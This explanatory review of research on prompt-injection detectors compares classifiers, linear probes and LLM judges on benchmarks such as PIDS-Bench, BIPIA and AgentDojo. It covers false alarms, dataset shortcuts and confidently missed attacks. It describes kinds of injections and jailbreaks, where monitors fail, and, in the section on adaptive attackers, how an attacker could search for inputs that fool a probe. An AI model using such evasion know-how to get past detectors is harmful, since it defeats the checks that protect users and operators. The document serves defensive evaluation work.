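The headline result does not apply to every product. Protect AI's detector flagged 8.3% of the public prompts while catching 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test. About three quarters of its false alarms on the hard-benign set came from the purpose-written prompts. Shire and Kim attribute over-blocking to training specifically on injections, because the two broad-safety models flag fewer hard-benign prompts overall than the detectors Shire and Kim trained. Protect AI's detector does not fit this explanation well, since it also specialises in injections but flags fewer public prompts than Llama Guard does. Shire and Kim's argument also relies on comparing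 thresholded results across groups, which they advise against in their own protocol.

Prompt Guard 2 flagged relatively few harmless prompts, but it caught only 36.9% of the attacks. Part of the reason may be that Meta defines an attack narrowly, as a direct order to disregard earlier instructions, and only 29% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench's main collection are of that kind. Shire and Kim tested the model only at its default setting because, they said, it gives a verdict without a usable score. As the previous section explained, it does produce a probability, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks.

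### No threshold met the target

Raising the threshold is the usual response to false alarms. Shire and Kim swept the threshold from 0 to 1 for each of the detectors they had trained, looking for a setting with an F1 of at least 0.95 that flagged at most 10% of the public hard-benign prompts. No detector reached this target in any of its five runs:

| Detector | Flagged at the threshold with the best validation F1 | Lowest rate with F1 of at least 0.95 | Lowest rate in the best run |
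|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 45.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 47.1% | 27.7% | 12.3% |
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 22.6% | 15.0% |

Adjusting the threshold helps most when the doubtful prompts have middling scores, and few of them do here. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of the hard-benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would change the verdict on only about 5% of them. This also explains why the best threshold on the validation prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs while the results hardly changed.

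Changing the threshold did not improve the published detectors much either. Protect AI's detector had its best validation F1 at a threshold of 0.002, which raised its false positive rate on the whole hard-benign set from 21.6% to 32.2%. The best threshold for deepset's detector was 0.986, and it still flagged 69.4% of the set.

Some of the difficulty comes from the target itself, since an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of about 90% even with no false positives. When Shire and Kim dropped the F1 requirement and used the hard-benign labels to choose the threshold, DistilBERT could catch 78.9% of attacks while blocking no more than 10% of the whole hard-benign set. Some companies would accept that trade-off, particularly if a second check follows. But to find the right threshold, they would need a good sample of their own hard-benign prompts, and an ordinary validation set would not contain many.

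### Training on hard-benign examples

Another remedy is to include more such prompts in the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 purpose-written hard-benign examples and retrained the two language models, leaving everything else unchanged:

| Hard-benign prompts flagged | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
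| Public | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The problem almost disappeared for the written prompts but remained for the public ones. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts was not statistically significant across the five runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 examples instead of 419 made no consistent difference. F1 on the ordinary test stayed the same, but on the specialised domains it fell from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT.

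The added examples resembled the written test prompts, and the detectors seem to have learned to recognise that style rather than harmlessness in general. A company that wrote its own hard-benign examples and then tested its detector on similar ones could easily believe, mistakenly, that it had solved the problem.

Shire and Kim did not try training on examples that resemble the public prompts, but their results by collection suggest it might reduce false alarms. The DeBERTa detector flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. Its harmless training examples included paraphrases of other prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly, and nothing from LMSYS. However, the collections also differ in what people ask, and Dolly contributed only 68 prompts.

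Kale and Vishwanath had more success by matching the harmless examples closely to the attacks, although they trained probes rather than text classifiers. They paired attacks in the training data with the same point in the conversation without the injection, and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack. Across six models, changing only the training data cut the median share of harmless notices flagged from 95% to 11% in applications the probes had trained on. The benefit extended to harmless instructions to people, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe had trained on such instructions, but false alarms on them fell from 81% to 33%.

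The drawback was weaker detection in unfamiliar applications, where the share of plain-text attacks caught at the default threshold fell from 89% to 58%.

### Code, legal text and altered formats

The domain-shift set tests what happens when the subject changes. GPT-4o mini wrote its attacks in the vocabulary of each field, and the harmless text came from collections used nowhere else in the benchmark. Shire and Kim give results by field for two of their detectors:

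| Field | DistilBERT: attacks caught | DistilBERT: harmless text flagged | Word-count model: attacks caught | Word-count model: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks about code but rarely flagged harmless code. On legal text from European Court of Human Rights cases, it caught nearly every attack but flagged a quarter of the harmless passages. That last rate is uncertain because it varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 20 percentage points. Neither problem is apparent from DistilBERT's F1 of 0.889 for the four fields together. A law firm would probably notice the blocked documents within days, but a software company might never discover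 the attacks it missed.

Of the published detectors, Protect AI's had an F1 of 0.910 on this set, Llama Guard had 0.792 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.190.

Altering the format of hard-benign prompts raised the false-positive rate further. Shire and Kim wrapped 333 of them in JSON, padded them with other text, or added an opening that resembled a system prompt. The DeBERTa detector flagged 71.9% of the JSON versions, 79.6% of the padded ones and 91.8% of those with the added opening. Across the three formats, deepset's detector flagged every prompt, Protect AI's flagged 45.3%, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33.2% and Llama Guard flagged 22.2%. The prompts were already difficult before they were altered. Adding an official-looking opening also makes a harmless question more like an injection, and nobody independently checked whether every altered prompt still deserved its benign label.

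### From a stress test to everyday traffic

None of these percentages estimates how many harmless prompts a detector would block in daily use. That depends on how often people send hard-benign prompts, and Shire and Kim do not estimate this for any application. As an illustration, suppose the DeBERTa detector flags 1.2% of an application's ordinary harmless prompts and 31.4% of its hard-benign ones:

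| Hard-benign share of harmless prompts | Harmless prompts flagged overall |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1.5% |
| 20% | about 7% |
| 80% | about 25% |

The shop's assistant would be close to the first row, and a tool for security trainers might be close to the last. The average also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. A security trainer using the shop's assistant would still have nearly one in three questions blocked, even though the shop's overall rate looked fine.

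Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, as in the first section's example, only 7% of the DeBERTa detector's alarms at its tuned thresholds would point to real attacks.

How often a detector flags harmless text can also depend on the kind of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Prompt Guard 2 86M flagged only 0.6% of the same AgentDojo outputs and none of those from τ-bench, although it had flagged slightly more of PIDS-Bench's public prompts than Protect AI's detector did. An operator choosing between them would therefore need to know whether the detector will read users' questions or tool outputs.

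PIDS-Bench covers only single prompts in English, so it does not measure how often a detector blocks a harmless question in Portuguese, or one that looks suspicious only without the message before it.

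## Testing detectors on unseen datasets

The detectors that Shire and Kim trained for PIDS-Bench did well on its ordinary test partly because their training data came from the same sources as the test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026), Max Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, measured how much such overlap can inflate a detector's scores. Fomin trained a detector many times, each time leaving out one whole dataset and then testing the detector on it.

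### How a linear probe works

Fomin's detector is a linear probe, which scores a prompt using the internal activations of a language model. In the main experiment the model is Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta:

1. Llama processes the prompt through 32 layers, each of which computes a list of 4,096 numbers for every token.
2. Fomin takes the list from the last layer at the token that marks the end of the user's message. Each token's numbers depend on the tokens before it, so this list can carry information about the whole prompt.
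3. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

With *h* for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for the constant, the last step is:

`score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b))`

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. Training sets only the weights and the constant, and leaves the language model unchanged.

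Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and only later as safety monitors, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a post about Fomin's research, says Anthropic and Google both use them in production. A company that relies on a closed model can also run its prompts through a small open model and apply the probe there, if it is willing to pay for the extra computation.

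### Learning the source instead of the attack

Developers often test classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all their prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The classifier is never tested on a prompt it was trained on, but the test prompts usually come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

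Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmless business e-mails, each with a subject line, and 1,000 jailbreaks, each asking the model to play a character. The classifier can separate them perfectly by checking for a subject line. It would then score 100% in cross-validation, because the test e-mails have subject lines too. But in real use, it would pass an injection hidden in an e-mail and flag a harmless request for a story told by a pirate.

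Leaving out one of these two datasets wouldn't work as a test, because the classifier would train on only one class. A third dataset, of e-mails that contain injections, would reveal the problem, because a classifier trained on the first two would label all of those e-mails harmless.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a similar experiment on probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts. One probe was 99.4% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections but caught only 1.2% of the harmful requests in one unseen collection and none in another. The researchers also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. Probes that were about 99% accurate on the original requests labelled 63% to 92% of the innocent versions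 as harmful.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections in e-mails, tables, code and tool results. Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn for testing. Six of the 17 contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A probe that recognises one of these eleven datasets can therefore label all its prompts correctly without detecting attacks.

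With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets. In other words, it ranked a random harmless prompt as more dangerous than a random attack 0.4% of the time under cross-validation, but 8.8% of the time on datasets it hadn't trained on. Fomin found a similar drop with three other models:

| Model the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, left-out datasets |
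|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation gave no hint that the Qwen probes would do so much worse than the others.

The overall AUROC may exaggerate the drop somewhat. It compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, and one that gives high scores in general can rank its harmless prompts above another's attacks, even if each ranks its own dataset well. Accuracy on single datasets avoids this problem. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on other prompts from the same dataset with one that hadn't:

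| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Injections and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Injections and harmless questions | 80.2% | 77.7% |
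| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. But the Enron row looks a lot like the invented example. The probe flagged 0.8% of Enron's harmless e-mails when it had trained on other Enron e-mails, and 17.4% when it hadn't. The other e-mail collections consisted almost entirely of attacks, so without Enron the probe may have learned to treat the e-mail format as a warning sign. Fomin did not test this explanation directly.

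Results on a single dataset also depend on which model's activations the probe reads. InjecAgent contains injections in tool results, and the probe caught 98.9% of them with Llama-3.1-8B but none with Qwen-3.5-2B. On LLMail, a set of injections in e-mails, the Llama probe's recall ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the layer and token from which Fomin took the activations. An operator can't determine the best layer and token for attacks that nobody has collected yet.

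If only one dataset is left out of training, the detector may still learn from similar attacks in another, which makes the test easier. When Fomin left out both collections of harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

### How much of the gap comes from shortcuts?

A single activation usually reflects several unrelated things, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to see what the probe relies on. This network converts the activations into a much longer list of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable idea, such as role-play or Python code. For Llama, the list has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at any token.

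Fomin then trained a probe on these features and retrained it with each dataset left out in turn to see how the weights changed. A feature's retention is its lowest weight across the retrained probes, divided by its weight in the full probe. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 in the full probe and a lowest weight of 0.06 in the retrained probes has a retention of 3%.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts with Llama and 22 (44%) with Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The Llama figure would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 30% and rise to 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

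The features contain enough information for shortcuts, since a separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But when Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, its average AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Other features apparently compensated for the loss, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

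A feature can also have low retention even though it detects a real kind of attack. For example, a feature that recognises attempts to extract a password would probably lose much of its weight if Mosscap were left out of the training data. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing training examples rather than from false clues.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows both effects. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates and fine-tuned DeBERTa on them. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split, but 75.5% accurate when three types of attack were missing from the training data. Labelling every prompt an attack would have scored 66%. Akhi then added 24 training examples of two of the missing types, attacks in encoded text and attacks split into pieces. Accuracy on a test built around those two types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Larger models and more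 training data of the kinds already included made no consistent difference.

But the classifier also learned from the 24 examples to flag text for being encoded, because all the encoded text in its training data was malicious. Its accuracy on harmless encoded text fell from 92.0% to 9.3%.

### Seven fixes that failed

Fomin tried seven established methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources. All but the last used Llama:

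| Method | What it does | Change on left-out datasets, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Penalises the classifier if a second one can still guess the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 patterns in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Gives prompts from small datasets more influence | −1.0 |
| Milder weighting by size | The same, with smaller differences | −0.5 |
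| Weighting by attack category | Gives each kind of attack equal influence | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Gives attacks and harmless prompts equal influence | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma) | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of the methods comes close to making up for a drop of 8 points or more. Subspace projection, which removes the patterns that identify datasets, raised the result on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing the same number of random patterns had almost no effect. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, so deleting it can make detection worse. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, and a better version of one of them might help more.

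Later work has modestly improved detection on unseen datasets. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify it, and take the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised average AUROC on left-out datasets by 3.8 percentage points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen. Asking the model to sort prompts into unexplained classes called A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". Larger training sets also narrow the gap for an injection probe, according to *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), though neither approach closes it.

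### The opposite failures of two released detectors

Fomin also ran Protect AI's and deepset's detectors on the collection and compared them with the Llama probe's results on left-out datasets:

| Share flagged | Protect AI | deepset | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.0% | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% | 96.6% | 68.0% |
| Indirect injections | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 68.0% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.0% |
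| Harmless prompts | 4.2% | 82.4% | 6.5% |

Protect AI's detector raised few false alarms but missed most of the indirect injections. The deepset detector flagged nearly everything, so its high recall is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

deepset's detector probably flags many harmless prompts because its training data covered a narrow range of them. deepset assembled 662 prompts, of which 263 were injections and the other 399 were drawn from questions and keyword searches. That range excludes harmless e-mails, documents and instructions. The detector made one error on a test set of 116 prompts, which gives the 99.14% accuracy stated in deepset's *deberta-v3-base-injection*. In Akhi's test, it labelled 97% of plain factual questions correctly but flagged all 322 harmless prompts that combined a task with a document. deepset warns that the detector may be "trigger-happy"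 and advises users to collect their own legitimate prompts and retrain it.

Protect AI built its detector only for injections, so its 0% on harmful requests that contain no injection isn't really a failure. Fomin's benchmark counts these requests as malicious because it tests for malicious prompts in general. The detector's 8% on indirect injections is a real weakness, since detecting them is part of its stated task.

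Detectors with perfect scores on password extraction may be reacting to the system prompt that every Mosscap prompt in the test includes, rather than to attacks. Protect AI warns that its detector raises false alarms on system prompts. The test can't rule this out, because the collection has no messages labelled harmless that include the same system prompt. HiddenLayer also describes Mosscap as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and benign messages, though Fomin counts them all as attacks, so some of the detections may be false alarms.

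### The author's own probe

The probe in these comparisons is Fomin's own, and Zenity works on security for AI agents. Fomin also chose the datasets and the definition of an attack. The probe was trained on data labelled by that definition, while the released detectors had learned other definitions. However, the released detectors may have had an advantage on data they had trained on. The collection includes deepset's own dataset, for example.

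Fomin compared the probe with three other systems at the same false-positive rate, which is fairer than comparing them at their default thresholds:

| System | Harmless prompts flagged by both | Indirect injections: system | Indirect injections: probe | Jailbreaks: system | Jailbreaks: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
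| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 64.9% | 60.0% | 62.7% |

According to the paper's summary of its contributions, the probe outperforms all three detectors on indirect injections at matched false-positive rates, but the results in its appendix contradict this for Prompt Guard 2, which caught nearly twice as many as the probe. A false-positive rate of 0.4% is also the most realistic of the three for an application that receives few attacks. Zenity Labs concedes that the probe's false-positive rate is "still quite high" and recommends using it as one part of a larger system.

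Fomin set the matched thresholds using the harmless prompts from the test itself, but an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. The best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) apply a single threshold to all 16 of their benchmarks instead of tuning it for each dataset, though they too choose it using the prompts they score.

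### Rankings change with the dataset

*Passing the Test You Trained On* suggests that buyers often can't use a public benchmark to pick the best detector for new data, because some detectors lose more accuracy than others. It compared detectors on BIPIA, a set of injections in e-mails, tables and code, and on tool outputs from AgentDojo. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

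PIGuard came first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of the injections at a 1% false-positive rate, but it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo at the same rate. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text similar to agents' tool outputs, led on AgentDojo with 82.2% but caught only 37.7% on BIPIA. A search for exact copies found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark.

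The format of the training examples seems to matter more than the attacks in them. PIGuard had trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short standalone prompts. When the researchers placed the attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others.

A detection rate from a single dataset can be very misleading. Protect AI's detector caught 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's collection but 78.9% of those in Akhi's, where the injection was inside a quoted document. Akhi built the prompts from 12 task templates and 48 short documents, so they are much more uniform than Fomin's.

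### Rewording an LLM judge

An LLM judge needs no training data, but someone has to write its instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of them and tested each on three sets of indirect injections and three harmless sets. The last column applies the results to traffic in which one prompt in a thousand is an attack:

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that would be real |
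|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request to classify the prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| The same, but naming indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Three worked examples added | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| The judge takes the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |

The security-analyst version seems to have made the judge more likely to flag text without making it much better at distinguishing attacks from harmless text. It flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless e-mails, close to its overall recall of 93%. It also flagged 40.6% of the prompts in OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Testing the judge only on attacks would miss these false positives and make it look like an excellent detector.

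Some wordings are better than others, however. Naming the attack in the instructions more than doubled recall and cut false alarms by almost two thirds. Fomin also asked the judge to reason step by step, but the judge ran out of space before giving a verdict on the attacks.

A judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can't be tuned smoothly, because each wording of its prompt gives only one combination of recall and false alarms. Fomin argues that this is true of judges in general, but *Passing the Test You Trained On* got an adjustable score from the same model by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first word. At a 1% false-positive rate, that judge, which also received the user's request, caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections and 78.3% of τ-bench's, but 8.3% of BIPIA's. Many of BIPIA's attacks only change how the assistant answers the user's question, which a judge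 looking for unrequested actions can easily miss.

Both tests used a small model from 2024. A much stronger judge, such as GPT-5.5, may be less sensitive to wording, but these results don't show whether it is.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a detector on a dataset left out of its training shows how it handles attacks written for another purpose, but not how it handles attackers who can test their prompts against it and revise them. Fomin makes this point and recommends adversarial testing as well. A detector could do equally well on familiar and unfamiliar datasets and still have a weakness that a persistent attacker would find quickly.

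Probes are also vulnerable, even though they read activations instead of words. Kale and Vishwanath note that an attacker who knows about a probe can search for inputs that make the model's activations look harmless, though they did not test such attacks either. If the probe reads a public model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker can do this without access to the company's systems, by downloading the model and studying how its activations respond to different prompts.

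## How confident detectors are when they miss

When a detector misses an attack, the score may be just below the threshold or close to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, attacks that score 0.45 and 0.001 both get through. If an operator sends every prompt that scores between 0.3 and 0.5 to a second reviewer, the reviewer might still stop the first attack, but would never see the second because its score marks it as clearly harmless.

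*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a paper from the University of Portsmouth, measured the scores that Protect AI's detector and the two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 gave to attacks they missed. These scores were close to zero on average, partly because the test's thresholds were so low that an attack had to score very low to be missed.

### Calibration and its error

A well-calibrated detector's probabilities match how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Similarly, about 80% of the prompts that a well-calibrated detector scores at 0.8 should be attacks.

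A single prompt either is an attack or isn't, so testers can check calibration only on groups. They usually sort the prompts into bins by score, then compare the average score in each bin with the share of attacks in it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of prompts in each bin:

`ECE = sum over bins of (prompts in bin ÷ all prompts) × |average score − share of attacks|`

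Suppose a detector scores 1,000 prompts, and all the scores fall into two bins:

| Bin | Prompts | Average score | Share of attacks | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 900 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

The ECE of 0.039 looks small, but more than a third of the prompts with a score near 0.95 are harmless. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap, is 0.30. The introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that scientific papers usually report the ECE, but that the maximum may matter more where the risks are high, because averaging can hide large errors. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, 2026) shows that the ECE can stay small however great the risk from overconfidence.

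Overconfidence is common in neural networks. Guo and colleagues found that larger networks tended to have a higher ECE, and they suggest that this is because training rewards ever greater confidence. Meta's penalty is meant to limit that incentive.

Guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content, have the same problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard was the best calibrated on users' prompts, but its average ECE was 14.4%, and the researchers say anything above 10% typically counts as poor. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard classified prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE of 34.9% made its confidence a poor guide to how likely each verdict was to be right.

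### Severity

The ECE treats a harmless prompt that scores 0.99 and an attack that scores 0.01 as equally bad errors. Biswas argues that a confident miss is the more dangerous of the two, because the application takes the low score as evidence that the text is safe. Biswas's severity measure therefore covers only missed attacks:

`severity = average of (1 − attack probability) over the missed attacks`

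If a detector misses three attacks and scores them 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02, the severity is the average of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, which is 0.99. If it had scored them 0.40, 0.45 and 0.47, the severity would be 0.56.

Severity doesn't depend on how many harmless prompts the test includes or how many attacks the detector misses. A detector that misses three attacks in a thousand can have the same severity as one that misses nine hundred, so severity is useful only alongside the miss rate.

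### One threshold for every dataset

Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset's collection of direct prompts, then kept that threshold for the other datasets. An operator does much the same when tuning a detector on a clean public dataset and then running it on real traffic.

The thresholds were 0.028 for Protect AI's detector, 0.004 for Prompt Guard 2 86M and 0.021 for the 22M version, all far below the usual 0.5. deepset's collection has only 399 harmless prompts, so about four unusual ones determined each threshold.

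| Set | Source | Attacks | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | deepset | 263 | 399 |
| Harmful instructions in documents | BIPIA | 60 | 778 |
| Behaviour-changing instructions in documents | BIPIA | 150 | the same 778 |
| Jailbreaks | A public jailbreak collection | 396 | 398 |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words | NotInject | 0 | 339 |

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark that tests language models, not detectors, against indirect injection. Its tasks are answering questions about e-mails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising news articles. It has 50 types of attack with five instructions each, placed at the beginning, middle or end of a document. All 25 models in the study followed some of the instructions. GPT-4 followed 31% of them, and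 the average was about 12%.

Biswas took e-mails and tables from BIPIA and added one instruction to the end of each document, where Yi and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often. The harmful instructions insert scams or misinformation into the model's answer. The behaviour-changing ones alter the form of the answer, for example by encoding, reversing or translating it, or by replacing words with emoji.

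Biswas left out BIPIA's other text attacks, such as instructions to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to give them low scores. In an early run that included them, the detectors scored attacks and harmless text about the same. But the distinction is hard to make, since Biswas also calls translating a response a benign instruction, and translation is one of the five behaviour-changing categories. Under the definition of prompt injection used here, a stranger's request for a book recommendation is also an injection, like the request for a flan recipe.

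Each category has 30 attacks, but BIPIA provides only five instructions per category. If Biswas used no others, the 60 harmful attacks contain at most ten different instructions, repeated in different documents. Biswas calculated the confidence intervals as if the 60 attacks were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

### Miss rates from 1% to 97%

The miss rate varied greatly between datasets, but severity hardly changed:

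| Detector | Measure | Direct prompts | Harmful instructions | Behaviour-changing instructions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Miss rate | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| | Severity | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Miss rate | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| | Severity | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | too few misses |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | Miss rate | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% |
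| | Severity | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

All three detectors caught most jailbreaks and missed most of the behaviour-changing instructions. They also missed more than half of the direct prompts, which came from the same collection used to set their thresholds. Some of those misses may reflect deepset's broader definition of an attack. Language may also have contributed, because deepset included translations of its prompts and the 22M model has no multilingual base.

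The 1% false-positive rate did not hold on other datasets either. On BIPIA's harmless documents, Prompt Guard 2 86M flagged 14.5% and Protect AI's detector flagged 39.7%. Protect AI's detector flagged harmless documents more often than those with a harmful instruction (35%) or a behaviour-changing one (31%). Its AUROC on both sets was below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

A better threshold wouldn't fix this. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of BIPIA's own harmless documents, Prompt Guard 2 86M missed 68.3% of the harmful instructions and 96.0% of the behaviour-changing ones. Protect AI's detector missed more than 98% of both. The detectors had looked better at the frozen thresholds than they did at a true 1% false-positive rate.

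Biswas also tested an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the probability it gave to "Yes" as its score. It missed 80.5% of the behaviour-changing instructions at its frozen threshold, but its AUROC on them was 0.909, so it could tell most of these attacks from harmless documents. It also flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, which left room for a lower threshold that would have caught more attacks. An operator could not tell from the miss rates alone that the judge needs a new threshold while the classifiers need better training.

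### The floor under the severity figures

A missed attack always scores below the threshold, so severity can't fall below 1 minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.004, any miss by Prompt Guard 2 86M contributes at least 0.996. Severity therefore had almost no room to vary, so it is unsurprising that it measured 0.998 or 0.999 and stayed the same across datasets and model sizes.

Biswas acknowledges this floor but replies that the average missed attack scored 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold. A factor of two is weak evidence, because scores spread evenly between zero and the threshold would also average half the threshold. The evidence is stronger for Protect AI's detector, which had a threshold of 0.028 and gave the direct attacks it missed an average score of about 0.001.

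*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it used a higher threshold of 0.5, at which severity could have been as low as 0.5. The attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed still had an average score of only 0.0107 for the 86M model and 0.0171 for the 22M model. The near-certain misses are therefore real, even though Biswas's thresholds would have produced high severity figures anyway.

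Biswas points out that systems that escalate only prompts with middling scores would let these attacks through without a second check, because the detector's scores for them don't indicate uncertainty.

### Why the pooled error hides rare misses

The usual ECE pools attacks and harmless prompts. Each input has a weight of 1 divided by the total number of inputs, and it can't add more than that weight to the error. A group of missed attacks can therefore add at most:

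`missed attacks ÷ all inputs`

Suppose a detector misses 10 attacks and gives each a score of 0.01:

| Inputs in the test | Most that the 10 misses can add to the pooled error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The same 10 attacks get through in both tests, but they barely affect the pooled error in the larger one. Real traffic resembles the larger test because most prompts are harmless.

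In Biswas's clearest measured case, Prompt Guard 2 86M had a pooled error of 0.062 on the harmful instructions, below the 0.10 that Liu and colleagues consider poor, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Across the three detectors and both kinds of BIPIA instruction, the pooled error averaged 0.146 and the error on attacks averaged 0.915.

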